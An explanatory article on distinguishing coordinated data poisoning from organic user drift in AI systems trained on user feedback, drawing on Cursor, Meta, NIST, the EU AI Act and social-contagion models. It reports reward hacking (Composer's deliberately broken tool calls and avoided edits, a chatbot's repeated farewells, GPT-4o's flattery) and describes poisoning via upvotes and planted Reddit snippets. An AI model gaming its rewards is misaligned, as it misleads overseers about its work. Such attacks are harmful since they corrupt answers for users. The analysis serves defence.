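# Telling Coordinated Data Poisoning from Emergent User Drift in Systems That Learn from Users

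## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn from its users?

Many machine-learning systems learn from their users after release, which means that their operators update them, or some component around them, using what those users do, write, rate or report. For example, a video site logs which clips people finish and adjusts what it recommends. A mail service retrains its spam filter on the messages people report, and a chatbot's developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train the next version.

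This feedback gives the operator cheap evidence of what people want, in quantities that no paid staff could produce, but it also means that strangers supply part of the training material. If a chatbot's users suddenly begin to approve of answers they used to reject, an organised group may be trying to corrupt the chatbot, many people may have changed their views separately, or the chatbot's own answers may have changed the users' views. The log of votes can look much the same in all three cases.

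Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, still learn mostly from data that developers prepare before release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this offline training the prevailing paradigm. But some companies have begun to train them on data from live use.

### One turn of the cycle

A chatbot shows an answer, and the user reacts by pressing a button, rewording the question, saying thanks or leaving. The operator's software logs the reaction with the conversation. Later, a program converts the log into labels (this answer was good, that one bad) or into rewards, which are scores that a training algorithm tries to raise. The operator trains the model on them, checks the new version and deploys it. Users then react to the new version, so each round of data depends in part on the model trained on the previous round.

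Honest feedback can still go wrong when a program converts it into labels. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. Simulated users supplied the reactions, and nobody was attacking the system. In a customer-service test, the customers saw only the conversation, not the database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done its job. The judge in this test, a separate small model, interpreted their words correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to be worse at the end (a rank correlation of −0.81).

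The feedback buttons also limit what an operator can know. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the feedback features available in May 2023: thumbs up or down, a text box, and a question about whether a regenerated answer was better or worse. They concluded that the design encourages simple, frequent, individual feedback and discourages input from groups. A patients' association that wants to correct an answer about its illness therefore has no channel of its own. Its members can only press thumbs-down individually, and their votes don't show any connection to the association.

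An outsider normally has no access to the training code or to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but anyone can write prompts and rate the answers, and that can be enough to change what the model learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks the model to choose at random between two sentences, one stating that an imaginary animal called a "wag" exists and one stating that it does not. The user upvotes the answer only when the model picks the false sentence. After training on such votes, mixed with ordinary feedback, the model made false claims about wags in quite different contexts. An operator who checks only for forged records will find nothing wrong, because the model did write the text and a real user did cast the vote.

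The remaining steps belong to the operator. Their design decides how far a false vote carries, as two commercial systems illustrate.

### Cursor: a new version every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) how it trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. It uses a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that it first applied to its autocomplete feature, Tab. The editor records how developers respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. A full round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It wants rounds to be short so that the data come from the same version it is training, or nearly the same one.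 Older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Jackson and colleagues describe only part of the reward, naming the model's edits as one ingredient. They report that when Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. They do not say whether these measures are also part of the reward.

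Each version must pass a set of tests before release, including CursorBench. The benchmark's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the scoring covers code quality and efficiency as well as correctness. Outsiders cannot easily skew the test because they do not write the tasks. But a test of general skill does little to catch a narrow planted change. When Hillel and colleagues placed false facts directly in a model's training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

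Cursor also reported two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. The training process at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. Developers who had started to bring vaguer requests could have produced the same pattern of fewer edits and more questions in the logs.

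### Meta: training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, or "love" reaction. Although only about 0.1% of messages receive one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reaction as a training signal because its meaning is clear and it correlated with user retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's rate of love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

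Because hearts are so rare, the researchers first trained a reward model, a separate model whose scores guide the training of the chatbot. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, an answer, and a label for whether that answer had received a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts in this set from 0.1% to 10%. The reward model's score, P[Love], estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Across ten chatbot versions that had already been tested live, the average P[Love] had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts.

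They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight on P[Love]. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and other reward models scored both. Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
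| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are real but small in absolute terms. A 28% increase in hearts raises the share of messages that receive one from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The last column shows the reward hacking. People tend to give hearts as they end a conversation, so farewells scored well, and the version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still continuing the conversation.

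The 10% matters most for manipulation, because multiplying the share of hearts by a hundred also multiplies the share of any false hearts among them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They tried to filter out feedback that punished the chatbot for proper refusals, but saw only marginal improvement, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to compensate. That reward penalises harmful answers, so it would probably not penalise a planted preference for one brand of vacuum cleaner.

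### Weights, rankings and retrieved text

Cursor and Meta both use feedback to change a model's weights. Feedback can also change a smaller component without changing the model. A mail service may lower a sender's reputation score after enough complaints, or a forum may rank a post lower after enough downvotes. An operator can usually inspect and reset such a score. The effect of one vote on a model's weights is much harder to isolate, and the practical remedy is often to restore an earlier version of the model.

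Retrieval changes a system's answers without any training. Many chatbots search the web and answer from what they find, including pages that anyone can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three open systems that run many searches and compile a report. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs these systems retrieved led to user-written pages, on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and some pages came up repeatedly across questions. The researchers then altered the search results in a simulation. Adding a sentence of about a dozen words to the snippet of one Reddit page led a system to recommend an Austin restaurant that does not exist. When the search engine returned an altered snippet, as few as 13 words put the attacker's chosen name into 38–51% of reports.

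User content can distort a system's answers even without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Other cases are deliberate. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search repeated a false story of Donald Trump's death that a Reddit group had planted, according to the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST (2025), treats control over documents that a model reads at run time as a separate capability from control over training data. Comparing old and new versions of the model will not reveal a planted web page, but deleting the page ends its effect unless a later training run has already collected it.

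### Poisoning, drift and coordination

NIST describes data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls a subset of the training data". In a system that learns from users, every user controls a subset of the training data, so the definition has to depend on the user's purpose. Data poisoning is supplying input in order to make a system learn something its operator would reject. Someone who plants text for a system to retrieve may have the same purpose, and news reports often call that poisoning too, although the model learns nothing.

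Emergent drift is a change in user input that arises from many users' own choices, with no organiser. It occurs, for example, when programmers switch one by one to a new version of a language and start rejecting suggestions in the old style. System-induced drift is a change in user input caused by the system's own outputs. For example, a chatbot that becomes more flattering, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in 2025, may receive higher ratings, which would alter the data for its next round of training.

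Coordination is dependence between accounts' actions that comes from organisation rather than from shared interests, events or habits. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, includes unplanned viral trends as "non-orchestrated coordination". Under the narrower definition, these trends are emergent drift.

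Authenticity, meaning whether accounts are what they claim to be, is separate from coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists who plan a protest under their own names are coordinated and authentic, while one person with one fake account is neither. Authentic accounts can also give dishonest input. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, which raised the expected attendance. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security would not have acted against them under the company's rule on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", since they used no fake accounts.

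### Organisation and intent

An operator who sees a shift in user input therefore has to work out both whether the users are organised and whether they mean to corrupt the system. The two questions are independent, and all four combinations of answers occur in ordinary life.

| | Sincere | Meaning to corrupt the system |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | A patients' association asks its members to vote down a chatbot's outdated answer about their illness | A shop hires a firm whose accounts report a rival's newsletters as spam |
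| Not organised | In the first cold week of autumn, shoppers start clicking on coats | Bored users who have never met upvote a chatbot's most absurd answers for fun |

Records of who did what, and when, mainly help an operator determine whether users are organised. Mannocci and colleagues observe that actions are visible, whereas intent is typically unknown and often deliberately hidden. An operator who finds that two hundred accounts voted in step therefore cannot yet tell whether they belong to the patients or to the hired firm. No organisation links the bored users, so a search for coordinated accounts will miss them, but the model will still train on their votes.

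Sincere and corrupting input are also harder to separate than a table suggests, because the definition of poisoning makes the operator the judge. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes an easy case, in which marketing firms flood Reddit's r/biohackers forum with promotional posts to steer chatbot answers. A harder case is a consumer group that campaigns to make a shopping assistant mention a true defect in the operator's own product. The operator may well reject the lesson, though the group may be right. A single campaign can also mix motives, when an organiser who knows that a claim is false passes it to followers who believe it and they all cast identical votes.

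## Why does it matter whether a shift is poisoning or drift?

An operator who thinks a shift in user input is poisoning will try to keep it out of the model, but if the shift is drift, the model should learn it, preferably soon. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in four countries, calls it "crucial" to tell the two apart. It recommends removing statistically unusual data points before training to counter poisoning, and retraining regularly on the latest data to counter drift. But after a shift, the latest data usually look unusual beside the older data, so an operator could apply either recommendation to the same records.

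### Fast and slow learning

Suppose a video site estimates how much its viewers like cooking clips. Each day it calculates x(t), the share of votes on these clips that are thumbs-up, and updates a running average, m(t):

m(t) = (1 − η) m(t−1) + η x(t)

The learning rate η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest votes. At η = 0.3, today's votes make up 30% of the new estimate and yesterday's estimate makes up the other 70%.

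Suppose the share of thumbs-up and the estimate of it have both long been 0.40, and the share then rises to 0.50 for five days. Each day the gap between the estimate and 0.50 is multiplied by 1 − η, so after five days the estimate has risen by 0.10 × [1 − (1 − η)⁵]. The rise is 0.083 at η = 0.3 and 0.023 at η = 0.05.

The rise could come from a campaign whose accounts approve of every cooking clip and cast one in six votes, while everyone else votes as before. It could also come from drift, if one in six of the viewers who used to dislike the clips now like them. The formula contains only the total, x(t), so the estimate moves equally far in both cases. Changing the learning rate therefore speeds up or slows down the response to drift and to an attack equally.

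| | η = 0.3 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the estimate after five days | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| If votes then return to 0.40: rise remaining after five more days | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| If votes stay at 0.50: days until the estimate covers 90% of the change | 7 | 45 |

When the change is real, the slow system needs more than six weeks to catch up. It also recovers slowly from false votes, so ten days after a five-day campaign began, it retains more of their effect than the fast system does. The error summed over all days is 0.5 (five days times 0.10) at any learning rate, so slow learning only spreads the error over more days. That helps if harm requires a large error, for instance one that lifts a clip to the top of a ranking, but not if harm is proportional to the error.

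A learning rate that falls over time can make poisoning easier. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) trained simple classifiers on streams of 400 examples, on tasks such as recognising spam or telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. A simulated attacker altered a limited number of examples to make the classifier less accurate. The attacks worked best when the learning rate fell quickly, and in that case they concentrated on the start of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri think this is because the classifier depends heavily on the first few examples it sees. When the rate was constant or fell slowly, and only the final classifier mattered, the attacks concentrated on the end. They recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few inputs, such as averaging the model's weights over the second half of the stream so far, but they did not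 test this averaging.

### Bounded fraction and bounded rate

Theories of poisoning usually assume that honest users stay the same and that an attacker controls a limited part of the data. Let P be the distribution of honest input, meaning how often honest users send each kind of vote or message. What the operator sees on day t is

Q(t) = (1 − ε) P + ε A(t)

where ε is the poisoned fraction and A(t) is whatever the attacker chooses to send. The attacker may adapt A(t) to the system and its defences. Wang and Chaudhuri limit the number of altered examples instead: the attacker may change at most K examples anywhere in the stream, and knows the whole stream in advance, the training algorithm and any defence. No real campaign knows tomorrow's honest votes, so their results describe a worst case. A guarantee in this tradition has the form "whatever the attacker does, the result stays within a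 certain distance of what honest data would have produced", and the distance grows with ε.

Theories of drift typically assume that all the input is honest but that the whole population may move, at a limited rate:

Q(t) = P(t), where the distance between P(t) and P(t−1) is at most Δ

Here Δ (delta) is the largest change possible in one day. The model is guaranteed to stay within some distance of the current P(t), and that distance depends on Δ. If the share of thumbs-up moves steadily by Δ a day, the running average ends up trailing it by Δ(1 − η)/η, which is about 2.3 days' worth of change at η = 0.3 and 19 days' worth at η = 0.05. A drift theorist would therefore choose a higher learning rate when public opinion changes faster, up to the point where random noise in the daily votes causes more error than the delay.

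Suppose the video site assumes a bounded poisoned fraction, but its audience has really changed. To keep attackers out, it ignores any day when the share of thumbs-up differs from its estimate by more than 0.05. When honest viewers move from 0.40 to 0.50, the site ignores every day from then on, and its estimate stays at 0.40. The guarantee required at least a fraction 1 − ε of the input to come from the old P, and now none of it does. Gradual change can have the same result. If the share rises by only 0.01 a day and η is 0.05, the estimate falls far enough behind that the site starts ignoring honest votes on the sixth day.

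The opposite mistake is to assume drift during an attack. Under the drift guarantee, the running average still follows the current input, but that input now includes the attacker's votes. If the attacker's accounts keep casting one vote in six, the estimate settles at 0.50 while honest viewers remain at 0.40. A campaign that starts abruptly can also exceed Δ, and then the guarantee no longer limits how far the estimate trails the input. The usual allowance for noise fails too, because averaging many votes cancels out chance errors only when voters err independently, and a campaign's votes all err in the same direction.

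The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb similar to the bounded-rate model, that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. But two of its own examples of drift could happen overnight: a data field changes from miles to kilometres, or a company merger alters who uses which data in a way that an AI system might mistake for a security threat. Attackers who know the rule can also move slowly. With η = 0.3, a campaign that raises the share of thumbs-up by 0.01 a day never triggers the video site's 0.05 limit, and after ten days it has raised the share by the same 0.10.

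*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes a version of this problem in systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal sensor signals drift. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and misses the real attack later. A plant could prevent this by not retraining, but its detector would gradually become outdated.

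Operators of most systems that learn from users have to expect both kinds of change at once, so a more realistic model is Q(t) = (1 − ε)P(t) + εA(t). Here, the operator may be unable to tell a modest change in P(t) from a change in A(t), however many votes it collects. Assuming that P is fixed or that ε is zero removes this ambiguity from the model, but not from the real system.

### Who bears the cost of each error

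When a system learns from an attacker, the victims often had no part in the feedback. If a shop hires a firm to report a rival's newsletters as spam, the rival loses customers and its subscribers stop receiving mail they asked for. Sometimes the damage is indiscriminate. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that used spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages blocked more legitimate mail.

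Discarding honest input can harm a minority whose behaviour was already unusual. Vassilev and colleagues explain that methods for cleaning training data commonly rely on poisoned examples looking different from normal ones, but a minority's examples may look different too. One method they describe excludes any example that makes the model less accurate when added. On a mail service, for example, 3% of users might want a Welsh-language bulletin that everybody else reports as spam. If the messages used to measure accuracy carry the majority's labels, the minority's "not spam" votes will make the filter seem less accurate, and the method will exclude them.

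A better detector of unusual data would not fully solve this. If a system limits how far any 5% of its users can move an estimate, that limit also applies to an honest 5%. The operator can instead keep a separate estimate for each group, so that Welsh readers get their bulletin and others don't, but an attacker who imitates one group then needs fewer accounts. Vassilev and colleagues report attacks on a single subpopulation that need only a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the subpopulation's size. They also cite a proof that some such attacks are impossible to defend against in general.

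Mistaking drift for poisoning can also harm the public. Suppose a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a common medicine, and within a day thousands of patients vote down a chatbot's old advice. If the operator takes them for a coordinated campaign and discards their votes, the chatbot will keep recommending the old dose, including to people who never voted. This error is also harder to notice than mistaking poisoning for drift. A planted falsehood appears in the system's answers, where someone may see it and complain. Discarding feedback leaves the answers unchanged, and the discarded votes may include the complaints that could reveal the mistake.

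### What official texts require

The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can also cause failures such as inaccuracy without an attacker, but leave these out of scope. The taxonomy's list of defences is therefore not much use until an operator at least suspects an attack. The taxonomy also creates no legal duties.

The EU's AI Act addresses drift and poisoning in separate paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later input, which is a form of system-induced drift. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent,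 detect and respond to data poisoning.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while paragraph 5 requires it to be "resilient". A developer who does not know why user input shifted may therefore not know which standard applies. It is also debatable whether someone who votes dishonestly through an ordinary feedback button is an unauthorised party exploiting a vulnerability, since the operator invited the vote. Neither paragraph expressly addresses the error of discarding honest users' input.

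As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind developers. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even then, Article 15 will not apply to most ordinary spam filters, video recommenders and coding assistants, because they are not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act's separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, already apply.

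Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. Paragraph 2, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, also requires them to analyse whether "intentional manipulation of their service" influences those risks. This arrangement suits an operator who is unsure whether a shift is poisoning or drift better than the AI Act's does, because a platform must assess a systemic risk whether or not anyone intended it, and considers manipulation as part of the same assessment.

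The Digital Services Act also comes closer to protecting people whose input a platform wrongly discards. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures against identified risks affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A filter that silenced a real minority could raise this concern, although the article does not set an acceptable error rate.

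After Romania's constitutional court annulled an election, the European Commission used these rules to open formal proceedings against TikTok over its recommender. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the investigation covers the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service". Article 34 is broader, because it lists inauthentic use as only one example of intentional manipulation. A campaign by real people under their own names could also fall within it, so a platform that looked only for fake accounts would have done only part of the assessment.

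## How do users move together when nobody organises them?

Users who have never met can start doing the same thing on the same day. They may be reacting separately to one event, such as a news story, or following what earlier users did. On a chart of daily votes, either kind of shift can look as abrupt and uniform as a coordinated campaign.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices between two options where each person's decision depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also covers strikes, rumours and walking out of a boring lecture. On a forum, one user might vote down a post before anyone else has, while another waits until twenty people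 have done so.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 thresholds are the same.

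In general, let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by round t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when r(t) no longer changes. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve (its standard deviation) increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a spread of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100.

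The formula also gives the timing. With a spread of 12, about four people act and the process stops. With a spread of 14, the running total goes 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 35, 76, 100, so 65 people act in the last two rounds. Both groups have an average threshold of 25, and a survey of the users' opinions would hardly distinguish them. An operator who saw 65 votes arrive together after weeks with very few might well suspect that someone had sent an instruction.

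Who is present also depends on chance. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population produce large riots.

Real people do not apply thresholds so strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who sometimes act too early or fail to act when their threshold is met, with an average error rate of 3%. In groups of 100 near Granovetter's critical point, strict thresholds led to almost full participation in only a quarter of cases. With errors, participation converged on 100% within about 25 rounds, and in groups of 1,000 within 10. Someone who acts by mistake can fill a gap that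 would otherwise stop the process, and larger groups have more such people. Mistakes can also start a cascade in a group that has too few natural instigators. An investigator who traces a wave of votes back to its first voter may therefore find someone with no plan or particular commitment.

Threshold models require users to know what others have done. Forum users can see a post's score, but chatbot users cannot see one another's thumbs-down votes. They would have to influence one another elsewhere, perhaps by posting screenshots of a bad answer, and the operator's log would record the votes but not the posts that prompted them. The models also describe only what could happen. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) complain in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* that researchers have rarely checked models of opinion change against real behaviour.

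### Information cascades

People also follow others because earlier choices contain information. An information cascade occurs when it is rational for people to ignore their own evidence and copy their predecessors. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can produce uniform and mistaken behaviour even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

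Suppose users of a help forum vote one at a time on whether a suggested repair works. Before anyone votes, the repair is as likely to work as not. Each user tries it and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Users can see earlier votes but not the impressions behind them.

Ann's impression is good, so she votes up. Bob can infer this from her vote. If his own impression is also good, he votes up. If it is bad, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that Bob votes up too, and that Carol, who comes next, has a bad impression. Her impression cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's vote. If the repair works, Bob would vote up with probability 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. If it does not, the probability is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. So Carol should conclude

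P(works) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 0.57

and vote up, against her own evidence. The next user, Dan, knows that Carol would have voted up whatever she had seen. Her vote tells him nothing, so he is in the same position as Carol and votes up too, as does everyone after him. A thousand up-votes then contain only as much evidence as the first two, although a system that averages votes would count all thousand.

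The formulas of Bikhchandani and his co-authors imply that, with impressions this accurate, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten users is 0.04%. If users could read one another's impressions instead of seeing only votes, a thousand of them would almost certainly get the answer right.

Cascades are easy to break because so little evidence supports them. In the example, the first two votes make it 75% likely that the repair works, and the next 998 do not raise this figure. If an expert whose warnings are right 80% of the time now posts that the repair fails, the probability drops to 43%, and users go back to trusting their own impressions. If the next user has a bad impression and votes down, the probability falls to 25%. Even a good impression would then raise it only to 43%, so everyone after that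 votes down. The log would show a thousand up-votes followed by only down-votes, a pattern that the arrival of a hostile group could also produce.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite research on a similar case outside the models, in which patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. But real users rarely calculate as carefully as the models assume, and they want different things, so experiments are a better guide to how much a visible score influences them.

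### The Music Lab experiment

In their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts described running the same music chart several times with different participants. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest each belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

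The researchers did this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the independent condition. Songs' popularity also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the ranking made the counts more prominent. Songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

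Audiences can come to prefer different things without a campaign, which makes comparisons between them less useful as evidence of one. In Music Lab, groups that differed only by chance produced different hits, though nobody was promoting any of the songs. A song could likewise become a hit among a video site's Danish users but not its Norwegian users without anyone promoting it in Denmark.

### One random vote

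Music Lab showed that visible popularity matters, but it did not isolate the effect of a single vote. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) did, using a news site where users vote comments up or down. A highly rated comment may simply be good, so later high ratings do not prove that voters influenced one another (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The researchers therefore randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

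A planted up-vote made the next person to view a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* gives the site's mean rating as 1.9, so one false vote added roughly half a point of real approval. The false vote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. Planted down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they attracted even more up-votes from users who apparently considered them unfair, and the final ratings did not fall.

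Up-votes led to further approval in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Taylor reports that the false votes increased the number of people voting and also changed opinions, since the same kinds of users voted up a larger share of what they rated.

A similar experiment on Reddit had partly different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to new posts and comments, waited four days, and subtracted their own vote from each final score.

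| | Number in the experiment | Effect of one up-vote on the final score | Effect of one down-vote on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Comments | 96,486 | no significant increase | −37% |

On Reddit, users did not make up for unfair down-votes. One likely reason is that Reddit uses scores to decide what to show first, whereas the site in the 2013 study ordered comments by time. An early down-vote on Reddit can push a comment out of sight before other users can counter the vote. The averages also hide very uneven results, because a few posts receive enormous scores and most receive almost nothing. Still, both experiments found that a single vote by a stranger can change how real users vote later.

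### Outside shocks and self-exciting activity

Users can also move together without seeing one another, when one event prompts each of them separately. At Christmas, millions of people search for gifts. In early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, shoppers in many countries suddenly wanted face masks and hand sanitiser, and the previous year's purchases gave a recommender no basis for predicting this. An operator can check some events easily, since holidays recur and news stories have a time of publication. A pandemic is harder to check, because there may be no comparable earlier period and the change may last for years.

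Most bursts combine an outside shock with imitation. A Hawkes process, a model that researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, describes both. It is self-exciting, which means that each event makes further events more likely for a while. The expected rate of actions at time t, such as views of a video, is

λ(t) = μ(t) + n Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where the sum covers every earlier action, and tᵢ is the time of action i. The term μ(t) is the rate of actions that come from outside, for example from people who read about the video in a newspaper. The branching ratio n is the average number of further actions that one action directly prompts. The function φ describes how long people take to respond.

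If n is below 1, one outside action leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) actions in total, including itself. At n = 0.5 the total is 2, and at n = 0.9 it is 10. So a small shock can lead to a large, long burst when viewers are keen to share a video.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, used this kind of model to classify bursts of attention on YouTube. They had daily view counts for nearly five million videos. Most of the activity was just random variation, but hundreds of thousands of videos had a burst of views followed by a gradual decline. The model assumes that most people respond soon and a few respond much later, so that φ(t) is proportional to 1/t^(1+θ), where θ (theta) was about 0.4. It predicts three shapes:

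| Cause of the burst | Before the peak | Decline after the peak | Daily views 10 days after the peak, compared with 1 day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing (n well below 1) | No build-up | 1/t^(1+θ), about 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing (n near 1) | No build-up | 1/t^(1−θ), about 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Internal spread (n near 1) | Gradual growth | 1/t^(1−2θ), about 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

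Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views each received on its peak day, and the measured rates of decline clustered near the three predicted values. They illustrated the difference with web searches. Searches for "tsunami" rose abruptly after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and soon fell, while searches for a Harry Potter film grew before its release and then declined at about the same pace as they had grown.

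### Can the shape of a burst reveal an organiser?

The Hawkes formula has a single term for all outside influences, so a headline and an organiser's message enter it in the same way. If a newspaper sends a thousand people to one video on Monday morning, a campaign sends a thousand to another at the same time, and viewers share both equally often, the formula gives the two videos the same expected curve of views over time.

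How fast activity declines after a peak depends on how much sharing follows. Hired accounts whose votes nobody copies will produce a sharp peak and a fast decline, and so will honest users who react to a holiday and then lose interest. A slow decline means people kept sharing something, and they may share a false story as readily as a true one.

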